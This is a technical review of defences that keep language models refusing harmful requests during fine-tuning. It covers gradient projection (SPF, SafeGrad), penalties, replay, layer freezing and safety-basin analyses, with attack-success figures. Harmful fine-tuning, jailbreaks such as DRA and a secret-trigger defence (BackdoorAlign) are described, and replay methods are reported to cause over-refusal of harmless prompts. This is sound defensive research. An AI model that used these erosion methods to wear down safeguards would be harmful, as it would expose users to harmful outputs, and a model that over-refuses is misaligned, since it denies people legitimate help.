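Zhang and colleagues based SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning) on a comparison of the gradients for refusals, mathematics problems and database queries. They applied singular value decomposition to each gradient matrix. The table gives the share of the gradient's squared norm in the strongest directions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Strongest directions | Refusals | Mathematics | Database queries |
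|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| 100 | 96% | 77% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 80% |

Mistral and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Part of the difference may come from the text rather than the model. A matrix's gradient is a sum of rank-1 terms, one per token, so short, similar refusals would produce a concentrated gradient in almost any model.

The refusal gradient also tended to oppose the task gradients. During training on mathematics and database queries, their cosine similarity moved around zero and often fell below it. When the similarity is negative, a step that improves the task would make refusals less likely.

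SPF checks for this conflict at every step:

```
G_task = gradient on a batch of 64 task examples
G_safe = gradient on one harmful request with a refusal

If ⟨G_safe, G_task⟩ ≥ 0:    use G_task
Otherwise, in each matrix:  use G_task - U Uᵀ G_task
```

The columns of U are the k strongest output directions of that matrix's safety gradient. The single safety example is a request for help bypassing safety checks, followed by a short refusal. In most tests, a general example like this protected refusals as well as a batch of 64 examples did. An example about one kind of harm did not always protect against other kinds.

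SPF checks for conflict between the two gradients across the whole model, but it projects each matrix separately. If the gradients conflict in one matrix and agree more strongly elsewhere, SPF doesn't correct the conflict. When it does project, it removes the task gradient's entire component along the k output directions, including changes that wouldn't affect refusals.

It can also leave some conflict behind. Suppose k is 1 and the gradients are:

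```
G_safe = diag(3, 1)      G_task = diag(-1, -2)      inner product: -5
After projection:        G      = diag( 0, -2)      inner product: -2
```

The projection blocks the first output direction but leaves the conflict in the second. With k = 10 on Llama, the part of the safety gradient that the projection ignores would have 15% of the full gradient's squared length, or 39% of its length.

### How far the safety loss can drift

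Even a step that removes the conflict completely can raise the safety loss, because the loss surface curves. Zhang and colleagues bound this effect for plain gradient descent with learning rate η:

```
Rise in one step       ≤ ½ · L_s · η² · ‖projected gradient‖²
Expected rise in a run ≤ L_s · η · (fall in task loss) + ½ · L_s · L · η³ · T · σ²
```

L_s and L are the maximum curvatures of the safety and task losses, T is the number of steps, and σ² measures the noise in the task gradient. For the same fall in task loss, halving the learning rate halves the first term, because smaller steps follow the curved surface of constant safety loss more closely.

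The bound doesn't depend on the rank of the update, so it covers full-parameter training. But the proof assumes that the projection removes the entire safety gradient, and a projection truncated to k directions doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also don't estimate L_s for a real model, so the bound doesn't give a numerical limit on the drift.

A companion result bounds the slowdown in learning from blocking k of r output directions at a factor of r/(r − k), or about 1.002 for 10 of 4,096. The bound assumes that the blocked directions are random relative to the task gradient, but SPF blocks them because they are related to it, so the experiments are better evidence of how much the blocking hurts task performance.

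### SPF's results

Zhang and colleagues trained for five epochs and measured attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and word overlap with reference answers for database queries. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | ASR before / ordinary training / SPF | Task score before / ordinary training / SPF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 1.5 / 7.6 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 84.9 / 84.7 |
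| Llama 3.1, queries | 1.5 / 28.5 / 0.0 | 26.4 / 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 23.6 / 29.4 / 1.8 | 28.5 / 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Mistral, queries | 23.6 / 34.5 / 4.2 | 12.8 / 85.6 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 12.1 / 14.5 / 0.3 | 70.6 / 80.9 / 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5, queries | 12.1 / 21.8 / 1.5 | 78.3 / 99.3 / 99.2 |

SPF kept at least 97% of the task gain in every case. It also helped protect against jailbreaks. The DRA attack succeeded against Llama 73.5% of the time before training. After training on database queries, it succeeded 100% of the time with ordinary training and 17.6% of the time with SPF.

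The models became safer than they were at the start, which removing harmful changes can't explain by itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to steps where the task and safety gradients agree, which SPF applies in full. Another possible explanation is that the models became more likely to refuse requests in general. Their task and MMLU scores rule out widespread refusal, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

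A harder test added 100 harmful examples to the mathematics data. After ordinary training, Llama had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4% and an accuracy of 84.9%. With SPF, the ASR was 0.0% and accuracy was 84.7%, but training took 28% more GPU time. The closest competitor, DeepAlign, which limits changes to the first tokens of an answer, had an ASR of 1.5% and an accuracy of 83.6%. A k of 10 to 20 was enough for SPF, and accuracy fell noticeably at 100 or more.

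The paper doesn't state whether these runs used LoRA, but one experiment suggests they trained all the weights. Five epochs on the 100 harmful examples alone, in batches of 64, take about ten steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002, ten steps would leave a standard LoRA update close to zero, because its B matrix starts at zero. Yet Llama's ASR rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. Qi and colleagues saw a similarly fast rise in full-parameter training, where five steps raised Llama 2's ASR to 50%.

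### SafeGrad removes a single direction

SafeGrad, which *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes, makes the same check for conflict but treats all the gradients as one long vector. When they conflict, it subtracts the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient, and it always adds some of the safety gradient itself:

```
g'      = g_task - (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe
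g_final = g' + ρ · g_safe
```

For the safety gradient diag(3, 1) and the task gradient diag(−1, −2), the first line gives diag(0.5, −1.5), whose inner product with the safety gradient is zero. SafeGrad therefore removes all of the conflict, whereas SPF with k = 1 left two-fifths of it. In a model with billions of parameters, SafeGrad changes the task gradient along only one of billions of directions.

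The drawback of this precision is that the safety gradient comes from a small sample of refusals, and another refusal might have a slightly different gradient that still conflicts with g'. SPF's wider block would cover many of these other gradients if they share the same output directions. SafeGrad's second line may compensate, because it keeps pushing the model towards refusals, including any it has started to lose.

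Neither line requires an adapter, so SafeGrad can be computed for a full-rank update. The first line is also the projection used in A-GEM, an older continual learning method that has been tested on refusals with LoRA.

### Adam can undo the projection

SPF's bound applies to plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments with AdamW. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and separately shrinks every weight towards zero. Both operations come after the projection and can move the weights in a blocked direction.

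In an example with two weights, the safety gradient is (1, 2) and the task gradient is (3, −4). A change is permitted if it is perpendicular to the safety gradient. The gradients conflict because their dot product, 3 − 8 = −5, is negative. Projecting the task gradient gives (4, −2), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient.

Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so it turns (4, −2) into (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (1, 2). It would have turned the original gradient, (3, −4), into (1, −1) as well, so here the projection makes no difference at all. With a learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1 each, the possible steps are:

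| Step | Change in the weights | First-order change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descent, no projection | (−0.3, 0.4) | +0.5 |
| Plain descent, projected gradient | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| Adam, projected gradient | (−0.1, 0.1) | +0.1 |
| The same with weight decay | (−0.11, 0.12) | +0.13 |
| The previous step, then projected | (−0.136, 0.068) | 0 |

Momentum also lets through some updates that should be blocked in methods that recalculate the safety directions. Adam averages recent gradients, so its step includes gradients that an earlier projection allowed but the current one would block. Zhang and colleagues used a momentum setting of 0.5, which halves the influence of old gradients at each step, so this effect should fade quickly in their runs. It would last longer at the more common setting of 0.9.

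LoRA has the same problem with rescaling, but weight decay affects it differently. In LoRA, decay shrinks B and A, which shrinks the update and brings the model back towards its aligned weights. In full-parameter training, decay shrinks the weights themselves, which moves the model away from the aligned weights. The movement is tiny in short runs. At a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.01, 1,400 steps shrink the weights by less than 0.1%. It could matter more in continued pretraining, which takes many more steps.

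The two-weight example probably exaggerates the leak from rescaling. In a matrix with thousands of rows, if the entries of the projected gradient follow a bell curve, Adam's first step would put about 36% of its squared size into directions other than the projected gradient's. If that portion were spread evenly, less than 0.1% of the step's squared size would lie in ten blocked output directions out of 4,096, and this leak would be as likely to strengthen refusals as to weaken them. Real gradients are less regular, and a small leak that always pointed the same way would accumulate. SPF's low attack rates suggest that the leak did little harm over five epochs. Recording how much of each applied step lies in the blocked directions would test this directly.

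### Projecting the step or changing what the optimiser trains

One remedy is to compute the optimiser's full update, including weight decay, and then project it, as in the last row of the table. The projected update is permitted again, and it still improves the task because it points against the task gradient. An implementation must keep the old weights, or intercept the update before it is applied, for one matrix at a time.

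The other remedy is to train only numbers that cannot produce a forbidden change. In the example, every permitted change is a multiple of (2, −1), so the weights become:

```
w = (1, -2) + z · (2, -1)
```

Only z is trainable, and it starts at zero. However Adam rescales the gradient of z, the weights stay on the permitted line. A step of −0.1 in z changes the weights by (−0.2, 0.1), which leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. Weight decay now pulls z towards zero, and therefore pulls the model back towards its aligned weights. The form W₀ + MP from the previous section does the same for whole matrices.

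Whether to build the safety directions into the parametrisation or project each finished step depends on whether the directions change during training. Building them in suits a fixed set, such as one from recorded activations, and also keeps the total update in the permitted space. SPF recalculates its directions whenever it finds a conflict, so building them in would mean merging the update into the weights and restarting the optimiser each time. Projecting the finished step is more practical in that case, but steps that were each permitted when taken can add up to a change that no single projection would allow.

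### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

A penalty discourages forbidden changes without ruling them out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, penalise the part of the update that Safe LoRA's exact projector, Ĉ, would remove:

```
loss = task loss + λ · size of (I - Ĉ) ΔW
```

Their motivation is that moving an aligned model's weights in the direction of the alignment matrix V keeps the model safe over a long distance, while moving them in the direction of harmful fine-tuning quickly makes it unsafe. They call this long, thin safe region a narrow safety basin. On their measure, Llama 2 tolerated a perturbation 13 times larger along the alignment direction than along the harmful one. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2-7B and 67 for Gemma-2-9B.

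These measurements show that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in a sensitive direction, which is unsurprising, but not that changes outside the alignment direction are dangerous in general. In a space of billions of weights, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet the earlier work that introduced the safety basin found that models stay safe under random perturbations of limited size, as Yang and colleagues themselves explain.

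The paper's second piece of evidence is that harmful updates are even closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than random updates are, with cosine similarities of about 0.0006 and 0.0085 respectively. The random figure looks wrong, because two random directions in the space of a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would typically have a similarity of about 0.00024, and less over the whole model. The published value is about 35 times larger and barely changes across six measurements, so it is a poor benchmark for the harmful updates.

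The penalty also has Safe LoRA's algebraic problem. If V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity and the penalty is always zero, for both LoRA and full updates. AsFT did change the models, so its experiments must have used a different matrix. If they used Safe LoRA's fast substitute, which is probably close to zero, the penalty would apply to almost the entire update, and AsFT would in effect pull every weight back towards its aligned value.

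An ablation in the paper penalised the part of ΔW inside the alignment space instead of the part outside, and the models were harmful at every penalty strength. This doesn't settle the matter, because with a matrix close to zero, the inside part would be negligible and penalising it would do nothing. Penalising the whole of ΔW would be the informative comparison.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, a tenth of them harmful. AsFT lowered the average share of harmful answers from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised average task performance from 63.1% to 65.6%. With Safe LoRA, the corresponding figures were 14.5% and 62.2%. The results varied little for λ between 0.1 and 10, but values above 10 reduced task performance.

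All of these runs used rank-8 LoRA. Yang and colleagues write that AsFT also worked in full-parameter training, but give no scores. Kim and colleagues compare AsFT with full-parameter methods, but their training settings list a rank-16 adapter for it. On Llama 2, they found that AsFT had an average attack success rate of 5.27% and a GSM8K accuracy of 19.71%, compared with 41.17% accuracy for unrestricted full training. Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured a GSM8K accuracy of 22.74% for the same model before any fine-tuning, so the penalty probably blocked the entire task gain.

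### Refusals as an earlier skill

Continual learning studies how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat refusals as the first task and the user's data as the second. They taught Llama-2-7B to refuse with 10,000 safety examples, then trained it on a new task with each of several methods:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises the squared change in each trained parameter, multiplied by its Fisher importance for refusals.
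- A-GEM projects away conflicts with the gradient of stored safety examples.
- Dark experience replay (DER) repeatedly trains on stored safety examples, matching the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's final internal activations on the new data close to those of the safe model.
- MagMax merges the safety-trained and task-trained models, taking each weight's larger change from the base model.

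The table shows results on GSM8K mathematics problems, with and without harmful examples in a tenth of the data. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by task accuracy.

| Method | Harmless data | A tenth harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0%; 24.8% | 76.7%; 22.4% |
| EWC | 44.8%; 23.8% | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9%; 22.6% | 16.6%; 20.6% |
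| DER | 0.5%; 22.0% | 2.3%; 20.8% |
| LwF | 2.7%; 20.4% | 2.7%; 20.4% |
| MagMax | 16.0%; 22.8% | not tested |
| Safe LoRA | not tested | 24.4%; 23.0% |

Gradient projection worked almost as well as replay on harmless data but less well on harmful data. Alssum and colleagues suggest that projection struggles when the new data directly contradict the old task. Replay with DER also restores refusals that the model has already lost, whereas projection with A-GEM is designed only to prevent further loss. SafeGrad's added safety gradient should also help restore lost refusals.

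Replay made the model overcautious. After training on the partly harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

An EWC penalty strength that is too weak for one task can be too strong for another. In mathematics training, the penalty left most of the safety damage in place. In programming training, it lowered the attack success rate from 46.4% to 8.7% but also cut the task success rate from 20.7% to 8.5%.

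The LwF scores for harmful data may be unreliable. For mathematics and sentiment classification, they match the scores for harmless data to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. When a fifth of the data was harmful, LwF's ASR jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

Alssum and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA throughout, but none of the methods requires low rank. EWC's formula, for example, adds one term for each trained parameter. Full-parameter training would therefore require storing an importance score and a reference value for every weight, which takes about 32 gigabytes at 16 bits per value for an 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison omits each model's task accuracy before fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate what share of the gain was preserved.

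### Freezing layers, neurons and rotated weights

Freezing is the simplest constraint to guarantee, because the optimiser never updates a frozen weight. The protection it gives depends on which weights are frozen. Freezing the embeddings and the first ten layers keeps the tenth layer's output the same for every prompt. Freezing only layers 10 to 15 doesn't preserve their outputs, because changes in earlier layers alter their inputs. If fine-tuning mainly disrupts the late layers that turn recognition of a harmful request into refusal, as Guo and colleagues argue, freezing early layers would preserve the recognition but not protect the refusals.

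Kim and colleagues compared several ways of freezing weights in full-parameter training. SN-Tune freezes neurons that matter for safety, up to 1% of the model's parameters. A finer-grained version freezes the individual weights with the largest gradients on refusal data. WSR-Tune applies the same rule after rotating each matrix into the directions of recorded activations, as described in the previous section. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three epochs on GSM8K, with ASR averaged over plain requests and three jailbreaks.

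| Training | ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Safety neurons frozen (SN-Tune) | 27.18% | 38.99% |
| Individual weights frozen | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| Rotated weights frozen (WSR-Tune) | 6.90% | 38.99% |

Freezing individual weights more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) and reduced accuracy by less than one point. This is more encouraging than the earlier result from Wei and colleagues, who froze half of the weights and still saw refusals collapse after training on Alpaca. The data may explain the difference, since training on mathematics did much less damage even without freezing.

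The neuron-freezing result is harder to interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 54.35% with SN-Tune and 9.28% with nothing frozen. Freezing 1% of the parameters is very unlikely to make a model that much less safe. Kim and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, so the SN-Tune models may have been trained with a higher one.

Rotation improved safety by 2.27 points over freezing the original weights, a much smaller gain than for the safety-tuned model in the previous section. Another test suggests that much of this gain could be chance. Kim and colleagues repeated WSR-Tune after reordering the outputs of each matrix and flipping some of their signs. Neither Adam nor the freezing rule depends on order or sign, so this should produce the same model apart from rounding errors, but the ASR was 8.38% instead of 6.90%, and accuracy was 39.95% instead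 of 38.99%.

The amount frozen also made little difference. ASR was 6.82% with 1% of the rotated weights frozen, 6.90% with 10% and 5.59% with 20%. Either the first 1% includes nearly all the weights that matter for refusals, or something else in the training procedure protects refusals. The rotation itself could do so, because Adam takes different steps in rotated coordinates even without a constraint. Running WSR-Tune with nothing frozen would distinguish the two explanations.

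Tests on prompts that weren't used to choose the frozen weights give independent evidence that the rotation concentrates safety information. Without rotation, the frozen 10% of weights covered 32.1% of the squared size of safety activations and 28.7% of that of mathematics activations. With rotation, they covered 53.0% and 35.9%. Rotation therefore protected far more of the activity involved in refusals, but also more of the activity involved in mathematics, which fits the overlap between harmful and mathematical prompts that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

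WSR-Tune builds its constraint into the parametrisation, so Adam's rescaling can't move the frozen values. The published rule blocks their gradients, but AdamW's weight decay could still shrink them unless the code exempts them. The rotation took 9.5 minutes and training took 39 minutes, with peak memory of 96 gigabytes during training.

Tests on newer models provide little evidence about task gains. Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy before fine-tuning, but other papers do. After unrestricted fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.32% on GSM8K, below the 70.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured before fine-tuning. Gemma-2-9B also fell below its published starting score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 12.12% of a set of competition problems after training on that set, while Mou and colleagues found that it solved 45.8% of a 500-problem selection before fine-tuning. Test formats differ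 between papers, but these models seem to have gained nothing from fine-tuning that a safety method could preserve.

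## How protection changes as updates grow

A defence that works in a short training run can fail in a longer one. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) with the best of four older defences was 4.6% after five epochs on harmful examples and 26.4% after twenty. All four defences mix safety examples into the training, so the experiments don't directly test subspace methods. But any method that blocks only the steepest directions should have a similar weakness, because the damage from the remaining directions grows with the square of the update's size. This applies to both LoRA and full-parameter updates.

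### Twenty epochs with a defence in place

The four defences minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

```
loss = α · (loss on safety examples) + (1 - α) · (loss on task examples)
```

SafeTune trains on a mixture of safety examples and task examples. Lisa alternates between the two every few steps and limits how far the weights move. BackdoorAlign attaches a secret trigger to the safety examples, and the provider later adds the same trigger to users' prompts. DeepAlign limits how much training changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of each answer.

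The table gives the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 5, 10 and 20 epochs, as percentages. The ASR was 1.5% before training. The harmful dataset had 100 examples.

| Method | Harmful data | Mathematics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5 / 97.6 / 100.0 | 7.6 / 9.4 / 14.5 | 28.5 / 36.4 / 45.0 |
| SafeTune | 25.4 / 36.3 / 64.7 | 4.5 / 8.4 / 13.5 | 20.0 / 28.0 / 38.5 |
| Lisa | 12.0 / 26.5 / 55.8 | 4.2 / 6.4 / 11.9 | 14.8 / 21.2 / 32.4 |
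| BackdoorAlign | 10.0 / 15.4 / 46.3 | 3.4 / 5.9 / 9.0 | 12.6 / 18.5 / 28.9 |
| DeepAlign | 4.6 / 10.8 / 26.4 | 2.9 / 4.3 / 7.3 | 10.8 / 16.0 / 25.0 |

Part of the rise comes from longer training, which does more damage with or without a defence, but the defences also became less effective. On harmful data, DeepAlign prevented 97% of the rise in ASR after five epochs and 75% after twenty. The share it prevented fell from 77% to 55% on mathematics and from 66% to 46% on database queries.

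Mistral's ASR was 23.6% before training. Five epochs on harmful data with DeepAlign lowered it to 10.5%, but it rose to 18.3% after ten epochs and 29.8% after twenty. The safety examples strengthened the model's refusals at first. Their effect may have faded because a model soon learns a small set of safety examples, which then produce almost no gradient to oppose the task data.

None of these defences confines the update to a subspace, so the table doesn't show how fast a projection method would weaken. It also lists epochs rather than update norms, so the effect of an update's size can't be separated from that of its direction. Small differences deserve little weight, since the paper gives two values, 21.8% and 27.0%, for Qwen after the same five epochs of training on database queries without a defence.

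The same paper's method, SPF, projects conflicting gradients during training and did not show this decline. After five epochs on harmful data alone, the ASR of all three models was within half a point of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues report that the ASR approached zero as training continued, and that Llama's accuracy stayed above 84% in the mathematics runs. SPF recalculates its directions as the weights change, so this result doesn't extend to methods with a fixed subspace. More training on harmful answers also made Mistral safer than it was originally, which projection alone can't explain.

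### The damage that projection leaves behind

For a small update x, the safety loss is approximately:

```
L(x) ≈ L(0) + g · x + ½ xᵀHx
```

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss at the aligned weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives there, which describes its curvature. If the aligned model sits at a minimum of the safety loss, g is zero and only the last term matters. That term is the sum of ½ × curvature × distance² over the eigenvectors of H, with curvature and distance measured along each one.

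Removing the steepest directions deletes the largest terms and leaves the rest. Doubling the update doubles every distance, so it quadruples what is left. Suppose that an update moves the weights by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 400 and by 1 along a direction with curvature 0.2. The steep direction adds 2 to the loss and the shallow one adds 0.1:

| Size of the update | Rise in loss, no projection | Rise in loss, steep direction removed |
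|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 33.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 2.5 |

The projection removes 95% of the damage at every update size, but an update five times as large still does more damage with the projection than the original update did without it. If refusals began to fail when the loss had risen by 1, the unprotected model would reach that point at an update size of 0.69 and the protected model at 3.2, which is less than five times as large.

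An update of norm η in a random direction raises the loss by an expected ½η² times the average curvature, whether its rank is 8 or 4,096. A full-parameter update should therefore leave more damage than a low-rank one only if it is larger or if training steers it into more sharply curved directions. An exact null-space constraint is an exception, because it protects the prompts it covers however large the update is.

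The formula also assumes constant curvature. Over a long training run, a projector built from the aligned model may block directions that no longer matter and miss ones that do.

### When training curves towards the sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a further reason why early safety may not last. An update can start out perpendicular to the directions that refusals depend on and then turn towards them. The paper identifies those directions with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small weight changes alter the model's answer probabilities on safety data. Its theorem requires three conditions:

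- A few directions account for nearly all of the safety curvature.
- The task gradient at the aligned weights has almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss turns the gradient towards them as training proceeds.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Only y affects safety:

```
task loss   = -x - 0.2·x·y
safety loss = 50·y²
```

At (0, 0), the task looks harmless because gradient descent changes only x. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the task loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t², which makes the safety loss about 0.5t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by 16, for example from 0.5 at t = 1 to 8 at t = 2. If the task gradient had a component along y from the start, y would at first grow in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time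 would multiply the safety loss by 4.

The general theorem gives a lower bound with the same fourth power for early training. When the initial overlap is negligible, its two steps together imply a loss of at least γ²t⁴/8, where γ is the strength of the turning effect. The published corollary multiplies this bound by the curvature of the sensitive directions, although the formal definition of γ already includes curvature. The extra factor does not change the power of t.

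The theory lets every weight follow its own gradient, so it fits full-parameter training better than LoRA. But the proof uses continuous, plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses Adam. It also assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral's starting ASR of 23.6%, though the paper states that weaker conditions are enough.

The evidence for the first condition is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, compressing each module's gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and found that the eigenvalues fell off sharply. But if each answer contributed one gradient, the estimate's rank could not exceed 100, whatever the rank of the true matrix. Using several thousand answers would be a better test.

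The researchers then compared finished updates with these directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full-parameter training. To estimate the quadratic damage, they calculated uᵀFu for each module, where u is the compressed update and F is the Fisher matrix. After full-parameter training, this score was higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary summaries or mathematics. It did not single out 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness, which the researchers tentatively attribute to intruder dimensions.

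Both the score and the loss it estimates quadruple when the norm of the update doubles. Some datasets may have scored higher only because training on them moved the weights further. Dividing each score by the squared norm of its update would show how much the differences depended on direction.

These tests did not measure the turning effect or the fourth power. As a rough comparison, ASR in Zhang and colleagues' undefended mathematics runs on Llama had risen by 6.1 points after five epochs, 7.9 after ten and 13.0 after twenty, far less than the sixteenfold increase per doubling that a fourth power implies. But ASR is not the loss in the theorem, and five epochs are already about 580 steps, which may be well past the early phase. So the fourth power is of little use for predicting damage in runs this long.

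The paper overstates its theorem by presenting it as a general problem for null-space methods. The proof analyzes an unconstrained training run. In the two-weight example, a method that removed the y part of every step would keep both y and the safety loss at zero. Such a method would fail only if the sensitive directions changed, and the paper's proofs treat that change as a minor correction. The argument therefore applies to checking for overlap once, at the start of training, but not to projecting every step.

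### The safety basin

Earlier work described the limit as a distance. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuning weakens refusals by moving the model out of its safety basin. Yang et al. formally define the basin as how far the model can move along two random directions while the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold.

Peng and colleagues thought the basin was unique to safety, because scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy did not show the same shape. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and programming when they scored each generated answer as right or wrong. When they used the probabilities of answers instead, the scores changed smoothly.

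The safety loss can rise steadily while the model's most likely answer remains a refusal, so ASR may hardly change until the model is close to failing. A low ASR after one training run therefore doesn't show how much further the weights could safely move.

The effect of a weight change on safety depends on its direction as well as its size. Chen and colleagues scaled several weight changes to Qwen2.5-7B to the same lengths as their random perturbations. Safety held up about as well along the direction of an official update to the model as it did along random directions. The safe region was narrower along the direction produced by one epoch of training on Alpaca. Along the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics and programming abilities remained intact. Moving a short distance along the worst direction they could find destroyed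 every ability.

They also prove a bound that holds for every direction, provided that the user adds random noise to the weights when running the model:

```
guaranteed safety = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) - ‖update‖ / σ )
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the size of the noise on each weight, and p is the safety score measured with that noise before fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 90%. The guaranteed safety score falls to 61% for an update of norm 0.003 and to 24% for one of norm 0.006.

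The norm here covers the whole model, so a norm of 0.006 spread over seven billion weights is a typical change of about 0.00000007 per weight. That is more than a thousand times smaller than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02. The noise has a norm of about 250. The bound is correct, but it becomes useless long before an update reaches a realistic size.

A more practical idea is to reduce the curvature before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with noise of variance σ² on its weights. To second order, this noise adds ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures to the loss. The model then lost less of its earlier performance when fine-tuned on Alpaca. The experiment did not test refusals.

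### More training does not always do more harm

Harmfulness sometimes rises and then falls during training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA for five epochs on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then declined. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished close to their starting level of harmfulness, although task accuracy usually kept improving. Zhang and colleagues found a steady rise instead. Both groups fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues probably trained all the weights, but the two studies also used different harmful requests and judges, so the difference in results can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

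The order of training also affects safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained rank-16 adapters on 5,000 examples each of code, German summaries and science questions, merging each adapter before starting the next. Llama-3-8B's ASR rose from 5.8% to between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order, although every sequence used the same amount of data. Training on science questions first raised ASR to 10.4%, while the two sequences that ended with science questions had an average final ASR of 47.7%.

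The damage did not always accumulate either. In one sequence, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task. A defence that passes a test on one task could therefore fail on the same task later, and the failure couldn't be predicted from the total number of examples.

### Comparing LoRA and full training fairly

Equal epochs do not mean equal learning. Consider these invented results for the same defence:

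| Epochs | LoRA: task gain / ASR | Full-parameter: task gain / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points / 3% | 10 points / 6% |
| 2 | 8 points / 8% | 16 points / 14% |
| 3 | 12 points / 16% | 20 points / 25% |

At a task gain of 12 points, LoRA's ASR is 16%, while that of full-parameter training would be about 9%, judging by its results at 10 and 16 points. Full-parameter training would therefore be the better choice for someone who needs that gain, even though LoRA looks safer at every epoch. A fair test requires saving several checkpoints from each run and comparing ASR at the same task gain, measured with the defence in place.

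Both methods also need a learning rate chosen for the task, since at a shared rate LoRA may look safe simply because it has learned less. Choosing the rate by ASR would be just as misleading, because the safest setting may be the one that learns least. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by performance on the intended task, as practitioners normally do. They point out that the original tests of Safe LoRA and SaLoRA used different layers, ranks, learning rates, harmful questions and judges.

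Researchers should also read a sample of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although they contained nothing useful. On models trained on Alpaca, where this problem is unlikely, Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings still did not agree with another judge's measure of compliance.

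A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of reusing 500 stored examples of harmful and harmless requests during each task. One trains the model on written answers, including refusals of the harmful requests. The other trains it to match the starting model's scores for each possible next token. The table shows averages over three task orders, with refusals measured on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

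| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: ASR | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Task data only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With matched scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

One Mistral model refused two-thirds of these harmless prompts, but task scores were similar for all the trained models, so no one could have detected the problem from those scores alone. Matching the starting model's scores kept both measures near their original values, which is good only if the starting model was satisfactory. Mistral already answered half of the harmful requests before any training.

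The same baseline changes how to read their Safe LoRA results on Llama. Llama refused 72.4% of harmless prompts originally, 11.1% after fine-tuning and 43.7% after projection, so the rise after projection was a partial return to its original behavior. Safe LoRA reversed 53% of the change in these refusals and 55% of the change in ASR. Shrinking the whole update could do the same, and without task scores after projection, there is no evidence that Safe LoRA's choice of directions worked better.

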